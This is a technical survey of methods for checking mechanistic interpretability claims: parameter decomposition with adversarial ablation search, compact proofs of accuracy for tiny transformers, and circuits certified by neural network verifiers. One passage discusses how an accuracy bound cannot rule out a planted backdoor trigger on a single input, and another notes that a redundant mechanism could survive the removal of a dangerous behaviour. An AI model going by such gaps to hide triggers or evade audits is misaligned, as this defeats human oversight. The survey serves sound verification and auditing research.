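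The words "every r" matter when parts cancel out. Suppose that part A raises a token's score by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would class both as unneeded. Removing only A lowers the score by 5, and removing only B raises it by 5, so the stricter test correctly counts both as needed, since the model uses each to offset the other.

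Nobody can try every r, and random values are likely to miss the most damaging ones. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each contribute 0.01 to a score, half of them positively and half negatively. Drawing each part's value in r at random typically shifts the score by about 0.09, because the effects mostly cancel. Removing only the 500 positive parts shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore search for damaging values by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving r in the direction that most increases the divergence while keeping each value between 0 and 1. The worst case is at least as bad as what the search finds, but ruling out anything worse would take a proof.

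### A decomposition that explains nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show why the strict requirement is necessary. For every data point x, they make up a separate part θₓ that gives the model's exact output on x and has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. They then add one last part, equal to the original weights minus all the other parts, with an importance of 0 everywhere.

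This decomposition is only a lookup table of the dataset, even though its parts add up to the original weights, each input needs only one part, and that part reproduces the output perfectly. Someone could build it from the model's outputs without looking inside the model, and it has no part for a new input.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, f(x) = 3x, and the data points are 1 and 2. The made-up parts are θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 3, and the last part is 3 − 6 = −3. On x = 1, keeping only θ₁ gives the correct output of 3, and so does keeping all three parts. But θ₂ and the last part both have an importance of 0 on this input, so the test may also keep θ₂ and drop the last part. This makes the weight 6 and the output 6, so the decomposition fails. A decomposition with a single part of weight 3, which is needed on both inputs, passes the test.

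The same requirement discourages a milder version of the problem, in which a method splits one general mechanism into many narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many parts available, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the extra features available to them. When they were made eight times larger, 57% of the features in the smaller version had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of the parts in the decomposition after the same eightfold increase.

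### Combining explanations of single inputs

The strict requirement also lets us merge explanations. Suppose the model needs the set of parts S₁ on input x₁ and the set S₂ on input x₂, and every importance is 0 or 1. Suppose also that on each input the divergence stays below ε for every r. Running the model on x₁ with only the parts in S₁ or S₂ amounts to setting r = 1 for the extra parts from S₂ and r = 0 for everything else, which the requirement already covers. The divergence on x₁ therefore stays below ε, and the same argument works for x₂.

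Errors don't accumulate when the parts for different prompts are combined. If the requirement holds on each of a thousand prompts, the combined set of parts has a divergence below ε on every one of them. Ordinary circuits don't guarantee this, because nobody has tested what happens when components from another circuit are added back. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from single prompts to tasks such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model. However, the argument covers only the prompts included in the combination, so it extends a claim about a dataset to more inputs, but not to all inputs.

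Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, ran a related check on the same language model. They made one decomposition for the prompt "import numpy as", one for "import pandas as", and one for both together. Of the 77 parts in the joint decomposition, 69 closely matched a part from at least one of the separate ones. This overlap is encouraging, but the two prompts differ by only one word.

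### Results on a small language model

The model is tiny by current standards, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They found 9,972 parts in use, and the model needed about 205 of them at each token.

Those parts only roughly reproduce the model. The original model's average loss on held-out text is 2.71. Keeping only the parts with an importance above 0 raises it to 2.94, the loss the original had after about 12% of its training.

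In the main comparison with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once. The decomposition raised the loss less than transcoders with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting those units. But the decomposition had the advantage of training on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had learned to match each layer separately. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, the decomposition no longer did better. One set of transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the decomposition.

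These retrained transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's activations at every layer raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained errors from earlier transcoders. The decomposition raised it by only 0.32 to 0.42 under all three test conditions. That stability is better evidence of faithfulness than the decomposition's lead in the main comparison, since matching outputs is not enough to show faithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that transcoders could match the behaviour of a toy model with a known mechanism while replacing a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits.

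The parts are less stable. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts, the closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained layer by layer. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, calling any one set of parts the model's mechanisms would be a mistake.

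### Six parts or 150

The strict test can completely change the explanation of a single prompt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest parts that would preserve this prediction. Six were enough when the prediction only had to hold with all the other parts removed together. Four of them carry the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. On their own, the six parts give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does.

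This six-part explanation leaves out most of the computation. Four steps of adversarial search over the other parts pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the right word, but they can't suppress competing predictions when some of the other parts are added back. The explanation grew to 150 parts when the prediction had to withstand such a search, and even then the search could lower the probability to 0.443.

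Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the existing work on circuits, because that work uses no adversarial search. They are probably right that many published circuits are too small. But 150 may be too many, because the search could tailor its ablations to this one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a search with that much freedom can be too strict.

### How much robustness to require

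For the whole model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the search on a batch of 128 held-out sequences. The outcome depends heavily on how long the search runs.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the altered model is much worse than one that guesses at random, since giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most about 10.8. The importance network had marked everything the search removed as unneeded, so the decomposition fails by the strict definition.

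Bushnaq and colleagues accept that it isn't robust enough and expect that better training would help, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal. Each inactive circuit adds a little interference, which normally cancels out, as in the example of the 1,000 parts. An unrestricted search can remove only the parts whose interference points in one direction, and the remaining interference can then overwhelm the output. To be robust to this, an explanation would have to count nearly every inactive circuit as needed, so it would no longer be short.

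Their partial solution is to make the search use the same r for all 128 sequences. A value of r that exploits the noise on one sequence is unlikely to work on the rest, so the search has to find flaws that affect many inputs. This matches how people would use a decomposition. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology applies one ablation to every input and wants the model's behaviour on other subjects to stay the same.

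Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to the question of how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically perform and on which data. That is sensible for editing a model, but less helpful for deciding whether explanations of single inputs will combine correctly, because the argument for combining them assumes a small error for every mixture of parts. They say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

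A damaging r is a sign that the list of needed parts is incomplete. The deployed model can't fail this way, since nobody ablates its parts in normal use. But noise that the researchers ignore is still in the model, and an unusual input might make it add up instead of cancelling.

### All ablations, but only some inputs

The requirement contains two separate "for all" claims, one about r and one about inputs x. The first covers every r in principle, although the search checks this imperfectly. The second covers only inputs in the data, here text from the Pile, a large public collection of writing and code, and searching over more values of r does not extend it to other inputs.

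Even within the data, sharing r makes the result an average. The search looks for

the largest value, over r, of (1/128) Σ_b KL(x_b, r),

where KL(x_b, r) is the divergence on sequence b. Like other averages, this score can be low despite a serious failure on one sequence.

The parts can behave arbitrarily on inputs outside the dataset. Suppose the second entry of every activation vector in the dataset is zero. A part that reads along (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 7) then behave identically on all the data, under every possible ablation, but differently on any input that makes the second entry nonzero.

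Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this in a 12-layer model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) had run an earlier version of the method on isolated prompts. When Vigouroux and Sharkey did something similar with the numpy and pandas prompts, the parts reproduced the model's output on both prompts, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model on ordinary text.

They addressed this by training on ordinary text at the same time, with a catch-all component to handle whatever the two prompts don't use. They could then erase the model's ability to complete "import numpy as" with "np" while barely affecting other text. They also swapped two pairs of output directions, so that the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". These edits are good evidence that the parts capture something real. But the ordinary text also came from the Pile, so the added training extends the claim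 to more inputs, but not to all inputs.

Labels also depend on data. In *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, one part of the 67-million-parameter model had a label that mentioned only German. Changing the part's strength, a single number, destroyed the model's ability to predict German text but barely affected French and Spanish. It also damaged Italian, which nobody would have expected from the label. The part's activating examples suggested that it wasn't purely German.

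A decomposition can also miss a mechanism that the model has but doesn't need. If mechanisms A and B can each produce the same output, the method can mark A as needed and B as unneeded. Removing B then never changes the output, so the decomposition passes the strict test for every r. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model with two copies of a copying mechanism, and their decomposition missed many of the parts involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in a decomposition for CSS, the language for styling web pages. Removing A to eliminate a dangerous behaviour might therefore fail, because B could still produce it.

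The importance network's listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It was trained on the Pile to predict which parts matter, and its predictions are not guaranteed to hold for a string unlike anything in that dataset. A researcher who has such a string can run the adversarial search on it to check whether the parts predicted to matter still reproduce the output.

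## Proofs that use a mechanistic explanation

Only a proof can rule out ablations worse than the ones an adversarial search finds. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of 755 tiny transformers, and uses an explanation of how the models work to keep the proofs short.

### From an explanation to a program

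Each proof has two parts. The first is a program C that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The second is a theorem, which the researchers prove by hand, that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy:

C(M) ≤ E(f(x, M(x))) for every model M of the given design.

Here f is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and E averages over all possible inputs x. Running C on a particular model then proves a bound for that model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

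Two programs can give a lower bound on a model's accuracy without any explanation of how the model works. One always returns 0, which is valid for any model but uninformative. The other runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it leads to a program that gets a good bound with far less computation than running the model on every input. A proof of this kind is called compact.

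Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the worst-case value, a method Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. A wrong explanation therefore leads to a low bound but never a false one, a protection that the usual tests of a circuit lack.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In the main experiment, Gross and colleagues trained a transformer to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and only about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 copies from different random starts, each on 384,000 random sequences. The average accuracy over all inputs was 0.9992.

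Each model's attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input contains one 50 and three 47s, the 50 gets about 93% of the attention, but with three 49s it gets only about 53%. The head's OV matrix does the copying. For numbers above about 7, attending to a number raises that number's score more than any other number's.

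Other parts of the model hardly matter. The order of the numbers has little effect, and so does the direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses attention. Removing the effect of position on the attention scores changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

### How each part of the explanation shortens the proof

The first shortcut uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average, which is most extreme when all the weight is on an extreme value. Gross and colleagues use a more careful version of this fact to show that the worst inputs repeat the same smaller number. To certify (12, 50, 7, 30), the proof only needs to check (12, 50, 12, 30) and (7, 50, 7, 30), assuming the most harmful order each time. Since order barely matters in these models, this assumption loosens the bound only slightly.

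The program can then certify many inputs at once. Suppose the last number is 30, one of the first three is 50, and the other two are below 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such inputs. The program puts each of the 50 smaller numbers in both remaining positions and checks it. If 48 of them pass, it counts 3 × 48² = 6,912 inputs as correct after 50 checks. It counts the other 588 as failures, although the model may get many of them right. For all 16.8 million inputs, this method takes about 180,000 checks. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

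A second shortcut relies on attention rising with the size of a number. Small numbers get so little attention that the program can assume the worst about all of them together instead of checking the effect of each. In one of the models, full attention on the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other, while attention on a smaller number could put a wrong answer as much as 43 points ahead. With 93% of the attention on the 50, the right answer still leads by at least 0.93 × 7 − 0.07 × 43 ≈ 3.5. Apart from some small corrections, a single check therefore covers every choice of smaller numbers up to 47. When the smaller numbers are three 49s, the same calculation gives about −16, so the program counts the input as a failure.

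Proofs of this second kind are sub-cubic and need only about 6,300 checks, but they require knowing in advance how far below the maximum the other numbers must be. Finding these gaps by the simplest method takes longer than running the model on every input, but the length of the proof includes only the computation needed to check them.

The third saving is that the program does not have to fill in the table of attention scores for every pair of numbers. The table's strongest pattern, in which the score rises with the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next. The program can compute this pattern exactly and bound the rest. It can treat the direct path in a similar way.

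| Proof | Average bound over 151 models | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention table | 0.675 | 2²² |
| Same, with a cheaper limit on what the simplification leaves out | 0.316 | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Simplifying further gives a much worse trade-off between operations and accuracy. Simplifying the attention table doesn't reduce the total number of operations here, partly because the program still has to compute the full table for copying. Gross and colleagues found no shorter account of how the weights do the copying.

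The advantage over brute force grows with longer lists. Models that find the largest of 20 numbers have about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and running them all would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof covers every input in under two minutes and gives an average bound of 0.884.

All these proofs have a gap because their theorems are about exact real numbers, while the models and the programs use rounded computer arithmetic. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but leave this to future work.

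### Why small errors compound

Taking the worst case of each part of a sum separately can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on y. The first part is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and the second is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2. The sum is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0, because they occur at different values of y and y can't have both values at once.

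Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the minimums. This trick works well when the explanation correctly identifies which quantities vary little. Without the trick, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

Errors in matrices are harder to control. The attention table is a product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the strongest patterns from each one, the remainders looked like random noise. In one model, the product of these remainders changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the true error is harmless. But finding this limit requires multiplying out the matrices, which the proof is meant to avoid. Methods that need less computation give much larger limits.

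| How the program limits the error | Limit | Equivalent change in the size of a number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out part of the product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Combine row-by-row limits without multiplying out | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

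With a limit of 97, the program has to allow for the model ranking a 36 above a 50. With 2,732, it has to allow for any ranking, since the numbers only go up to 63, so the bound on accuracy is vacuous. Both limits are correct, but they assume that every matrix stretches the error left by the previous one in the most harmful direction. The real matrices don't do this, but the program can't establish that with little computation.

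The error bound gets looser with more layers. Suppose each layer of a network adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double any error it receives. After ten layers, the upper bound on the error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 10, about a thousand times the error from one layer, even if the actual errors mostly cancel.

Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise fails to build up in a particular network. If they are right, better interpretability would not be enough to produce compact proofs for deep models. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical behaviour instead. Methods that estimate rare failures without a proof are based on the same idea.

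### A guaranteed average is not a guarantee for each input

The bound of 0.953 is on average accuracy over all 16,777,216 possible inputs, so it has wider coverage than most results in interpretability. But an average of 0.953 allows failures on about 787,000 inputs, and the bound doesn't show which ones.

Suppose somebody had trained a model to give a wrong answer only on the sequence (7, 41, 3, 22). Its accuracy would be 0.99999994, so a lower bound of 0.953 on a model's accuracy is no evidence against such a trigger.

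For a claim about each input, the program would have to prove that

s(x, m) − s(x, j) > 0 for every input x and every wrong answer j,

where m is the largest number in x and s(x, j) is the model's score for answer j. Because the number of failures must be whole, an accuracy bound implies the universal claim only if it is above 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of inputs. For four numbers, that means a bound above 0.99999994.

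A typical one of these models has an accuracy of 0.9992, which means about 13,400 wrong answers, so no proof could show that it is always right. The cubic proof allows nearly 60 times as many failures as the models have, so most of the inputs it fails to certify are ones the models get right.

The program's intermediate steps prove more than the final average, though. The program certifies inputs in groups, and the model is right on every input in a group that passes. In the earlier example, that is a universal claim about 6,912 sequences. A planted trigger could not be among them, so an auditor would only need to search the inputs that did not pass. The auditor could run the model on all of those when the input has four numbers, but with 20 numbers about 10³⁵ inputs would remain, which is too many to check.

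Gross and colleagues point out that these group results also give a bound for any other distribution of valid inputs, including one chosen by an adversary. But the bound falls to zero if the adversary puts all the weight on one uncertified input.

A random sample could support a higher figure for average accuracy than the proof does. If a thousand random tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that accuracy is above 0.997. The proof is more useful for providing certainty about the groups that pass and for testing the explanation strictly.

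The method also needs an exact definition of success. The task of finding the largest of four numbers has one, and Gross and colleagues note that f can be any measure with a formal specification. Nobody has formally specified what counts as a deceptive answer or a dangerous instruction.

### Modular addition and permutations

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a model with an MLP. The model, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, so it has only 3,481 possible inputs. Earlier work had found that the model represents numbers as waves, but had treated the MLP as a black box.

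Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate an integral. For a wave of frequency k and a candidate answer c,

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron corresponds to one value of φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2 in the part they analyse, so the spacing of the neurons' φ values limits how far the rectangles can be from the true area.

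This limit doesn't depend on a, b or c, so it holds for every input, and the program computes it without running the model on any input. It covers how closely the neurons follow the integral, but not whether the model's answers are right. The limit is also loose. Relative to the average size of the integral, it was between 0.48 and 0.70 for the model's four main frequencies, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. In retrained models where the integral was a good description, the median limit was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive method. The explanation clearly helps, but an error half the average size of the integral could still change an answer.

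*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) returns to proofs about accuracy. It studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two permutations of five objects into one. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 input pairs. Two earlier studies had given conflicting explanations of such networks, and compact proofs offered a way to compare explanations.

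Their program first builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the symmetry in the explanation, the idealized network scores the right answer higher by the same margin on every pair, so one run is enough to find it. The program then calculates an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones on each pair. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right on that pair.

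Across 100 trained networks, the bound was at least 95% for 45 of them and zero for about half, with a mean of 50.4%. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair. For one example network the bound was 100%, so the proof establishes a universal claim in that case: all 14,400 pairs passed.

Many of the failures were informative, because when Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 departed from the explanation in specific ways. For the other 55, the mean bound was 91.7%. They also wrote a program based on one of the earlier explanations, in which neurons respond to certain subsets of permutations, and it gave a bound of zero for every network.

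A bound of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because their program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A high bound is much stronger evidence in favour. The ablation-style experiments that had accompanied the earlier explanation gave only weak evidence for it. When Wu and colleagues repeated them, they got similar results even on a network that the explanation could not fit.

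In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) judge several interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science. They find compact proofs promising, partly because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. Jaburi also worked on the permutation proofs. There is a good case for using compact proofs to grade explanations, at least for networks small enough that the bounds are not all zero.

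### Attempts on language models

All these proofs required people to write a new argument for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. The test model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories.

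The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If eₗ is the limit on the difference between the model's activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction at layer l, then

eₗ = Kₗ eₗ₋₁ + tₗ,

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can stretch a difference and tₗ is the new error it introduces. Part of tₗ comes from interactions between features. A neuron's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each, and a short proof can't examine every combination.

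The resulting bounds are vacuous for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer. Training the crosscoder to avoid interactions helped, raising the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60% while barely worsening reconstruction. Even a complete proof of this kind would have a narrower scope than the proof about four numbers, because it would be about the model's loss on the training dataset.

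Work on larger models has concentrated on small regions around particular inputs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify which token an attention head attends to most when the vectors for all the input tokens can vary slightly. They tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that the original IOI study identified as detectors of repeated names. When each entry of the input vectors could change by up to 0.0005, they could certify that one head's main target stayed the same on all 60 prompts tested, but could do so for the other head on only one prompt. Attention on the original prompts would not have revealed such a large difference.

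These regions are extremely small. In Zhang and colleagues' calibration, even changes two to four times as large cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A region of that size contains no other prompt, so the certificate covers the head's sensitivity to small disturbances but not its behaviour on other text. Beyond the first layer, the method also relies on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, and this is weaker than a proof. In the largest model they tried, GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), they certified 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%.

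Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use regions that do contain other sentences. For each word, they take the region spanned by the vectors of its synonyms, then prove a bound on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can deviate from the model it describes. In an early layer of GPT-2, they could typically prove that no entry of the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by more than 1, which is about as much as swapping synonyms can change the activations themselves. The bounds were larger in later layers. An adversarial search also found larger errors there, so loose proofs are not the only reason the bounds grew.

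Retraining one autoencoder with the proof in mind cut its limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a sentence could be proven to stay among the strongest throughout the region. Current methods can't follow the full set of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately and build the region for a later layer from activations of altered sentences. Verifiers can do more for circuits in smaller networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits with guarantees over continuous regions of inputs.

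## Circuits certified by neural network verifiers

Gross and colleagues had to write a new theorem for each kind of network they studied. Verifiers are general-purpose programs, so their users only have to supply a network, an input domain and a property. Researchers have mostly used verifiers on image classifiers and small control systems, but a verifier can also check whether a circuit matches the network it came from.

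### How a verifier proves a bound

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as deciding whether

ψ(f(x)) holds for every x ∈ X,

where f is the network, X is the input domain and ψ is the property. Verifiers try either to find a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false, or to show that none exists.

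Most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which works out limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. Take a network with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.5. The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 2 on the same input, since that would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1.

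A tighter method, called CROWN, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the function max(0, t) never rises above the straight line (t + 2)/2. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which improves the limit from 4 to 3, but we need 2.5.

The last step is to split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If both neurons are on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is on, y is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 2. If both are off, y is 0. So y never exceeds 2, and the property holds.

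Two neurons gave four cases, and n neurons can give 2ⁿ. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest problems. Verifiers therefore split cases only when the limits are too loose, and they stop after a set time. A verifier that hasn't finished by then returns "unknown", which is neither a proof nor a refutation.

Loose bounds get worse with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds, the final bounds changed by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

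### Running a network and its circuit side by side

In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan showed how to certify circuits this way in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They make a copy of the network, set everything outside the circuit to zero in the copy, and feed the same input to both. The pair forms one larger network, which an ordinary verifier can handle. The property to prove is

|f_G(z)ₖ − f_C(z)ₖ| ≤ δ for every z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

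Here f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit, x is an image from the dataset and k is its correct class. The condition on z lets every pixel value change independently by up to ε. The circuit's score for the correct class must stay within δ of the network's score for all such changes.

To find a circuit, they started with the full network and went through its components from the last layer to the first. They removed a component only if the verifier could prove that the bound still held around each of three images from the same class. For comparison, they ran the usual search, which goes through the components in the same order but checks only the three images themselves. They then used the verifier to test whether the resulting circuits were robust, meaning that the bound held throughout the regions around the images.

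The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), or help steer a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The aircraft network outputs a single number, so its bound applies directly to that number.

| Network | Components | Radius ε | Usual circuits that were robust | Average size, usual | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
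|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 0.010 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The usual search took less than a second on average, but most of the circuits it found failed. The certified circuits were all robust, which was guaranteed because the procedure never removes a component without a proof, and they needed only about one to three extra components. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time.

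How often the usual circuits fail depends heavily on how agreement is defined. The tolerance δ was 2 for MNIST, and the bound covered only the correct class's score, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class from the network. Hadad and colleagues also tried a test that requires the circuit to preserve half of the network's margin between the top two classes. On MNIST, 73% of the usual circuits passed this test, with an average of 5.2 neurons, compared with 12 for the certified circuits. When all ten scores had to stay within 4 of the network's, only 6% of the usual circuits passed.

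They also certified circuits against changes in the ablation. Here the verifier proves that the circuit stays within δ of the network on the original images when the rest of the network is set to any values it could produce on inputs in the region. This is a proof, while Bushnaq and colleagues could only search for damaging ablations, but it covers a much narrower set of replacement values. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the rest of the network to zero passed, as did 33% to 63% of those found using mean values.

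The certified circuits were again about the same size as the others. For CIFAR-10, they kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters (91%) after 90 minutes of computation, so they hardly simplified the network.

### What the regions contain

Each certificate covers tiny regions around three images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the GTSRB radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The region around a photograph of a traffic sign then contains no other 8-bit image, not even one of the same sign taken a second later.

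The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.015 allows changes of nearly four brightness steps per pixel. The resulting region occupies only about 10⁻⁴⁶⁷⁸ of the space of possible inputs. Nearly all of that space is visual noise, which a circuit doesn't need to explain, but the region also excludes nearly all real photographs. The certificate proves that the claim holds for every input in the region, but provides no evidence that the same circuit recognizes birds in general.

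Larger regions make the circuits less useful because more components have to be included, and a circuit certified on a region large enough to be interesting may leave out very little. On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.005 to 0.05 raised the average size of the certified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. For TaxiNet, a radius of 0.01 required 7.9 of the 8 filters. Some of the extra components may be necessary on the additional inputs, and others may be included only because the verifier could not complete the proof without them.

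Zhang and colleagues also built regions with a more meaningful shape than a ball. Each region covered five paraphrases of a sentence and everything between them, and the regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual balls. Two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, had looked equally stable in the balls. In the paraphrase regions, one head's main target was provably stable in 43% to 57% of cases, depending on the set of paraphrases, and the other's in 0% to 57%.

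### When several circuits agree on every input

Even a proof that covers the whole input domain can leave the mechanism undecided. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The network has six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0.

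It combines them all with XOR. Equal terms cancel, so the output is always x₂.

The circuit {v₁} gives the right answer on all four possible inputs because it copies x₂. The circuit {v₂, v₄} does too, because it computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂), which equals x₂. The two circuits share no components, and neither works if any of its components is removed. Someone who found the first circuit would say that the network ignores x₁, while someone who found the second would say that it uses x₁ twice.

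Certifying the ablation values does not distinguish the two circuits. If the components outside either circuit take their values from another input, those values always combine to 0, so both circuits still give the right answer.

The stricter test from parameter decomposition rejects both circuits, because it lets us add back any of the other components separately, and adding v₃ to either circuit changes the output to x₁ ⊕ x₂. Only circuits that contain all of v₁ to v₅ pass, so the test gives essentially one answer, which leaves out at most a component that is always 0.

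In the same example, a search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}. This circuit is correct and removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave a correct circuit with a single component.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, tested every possible circuit, and found 85 that made no errors on the test data. XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise, so this test nearly covers the domain.

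They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to every neuron in it. The circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations each on average, and 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for each. They found both, with 159 ways of matching the algorithms' steps to neurons. Every match predicted the effects of interventions perfectly.

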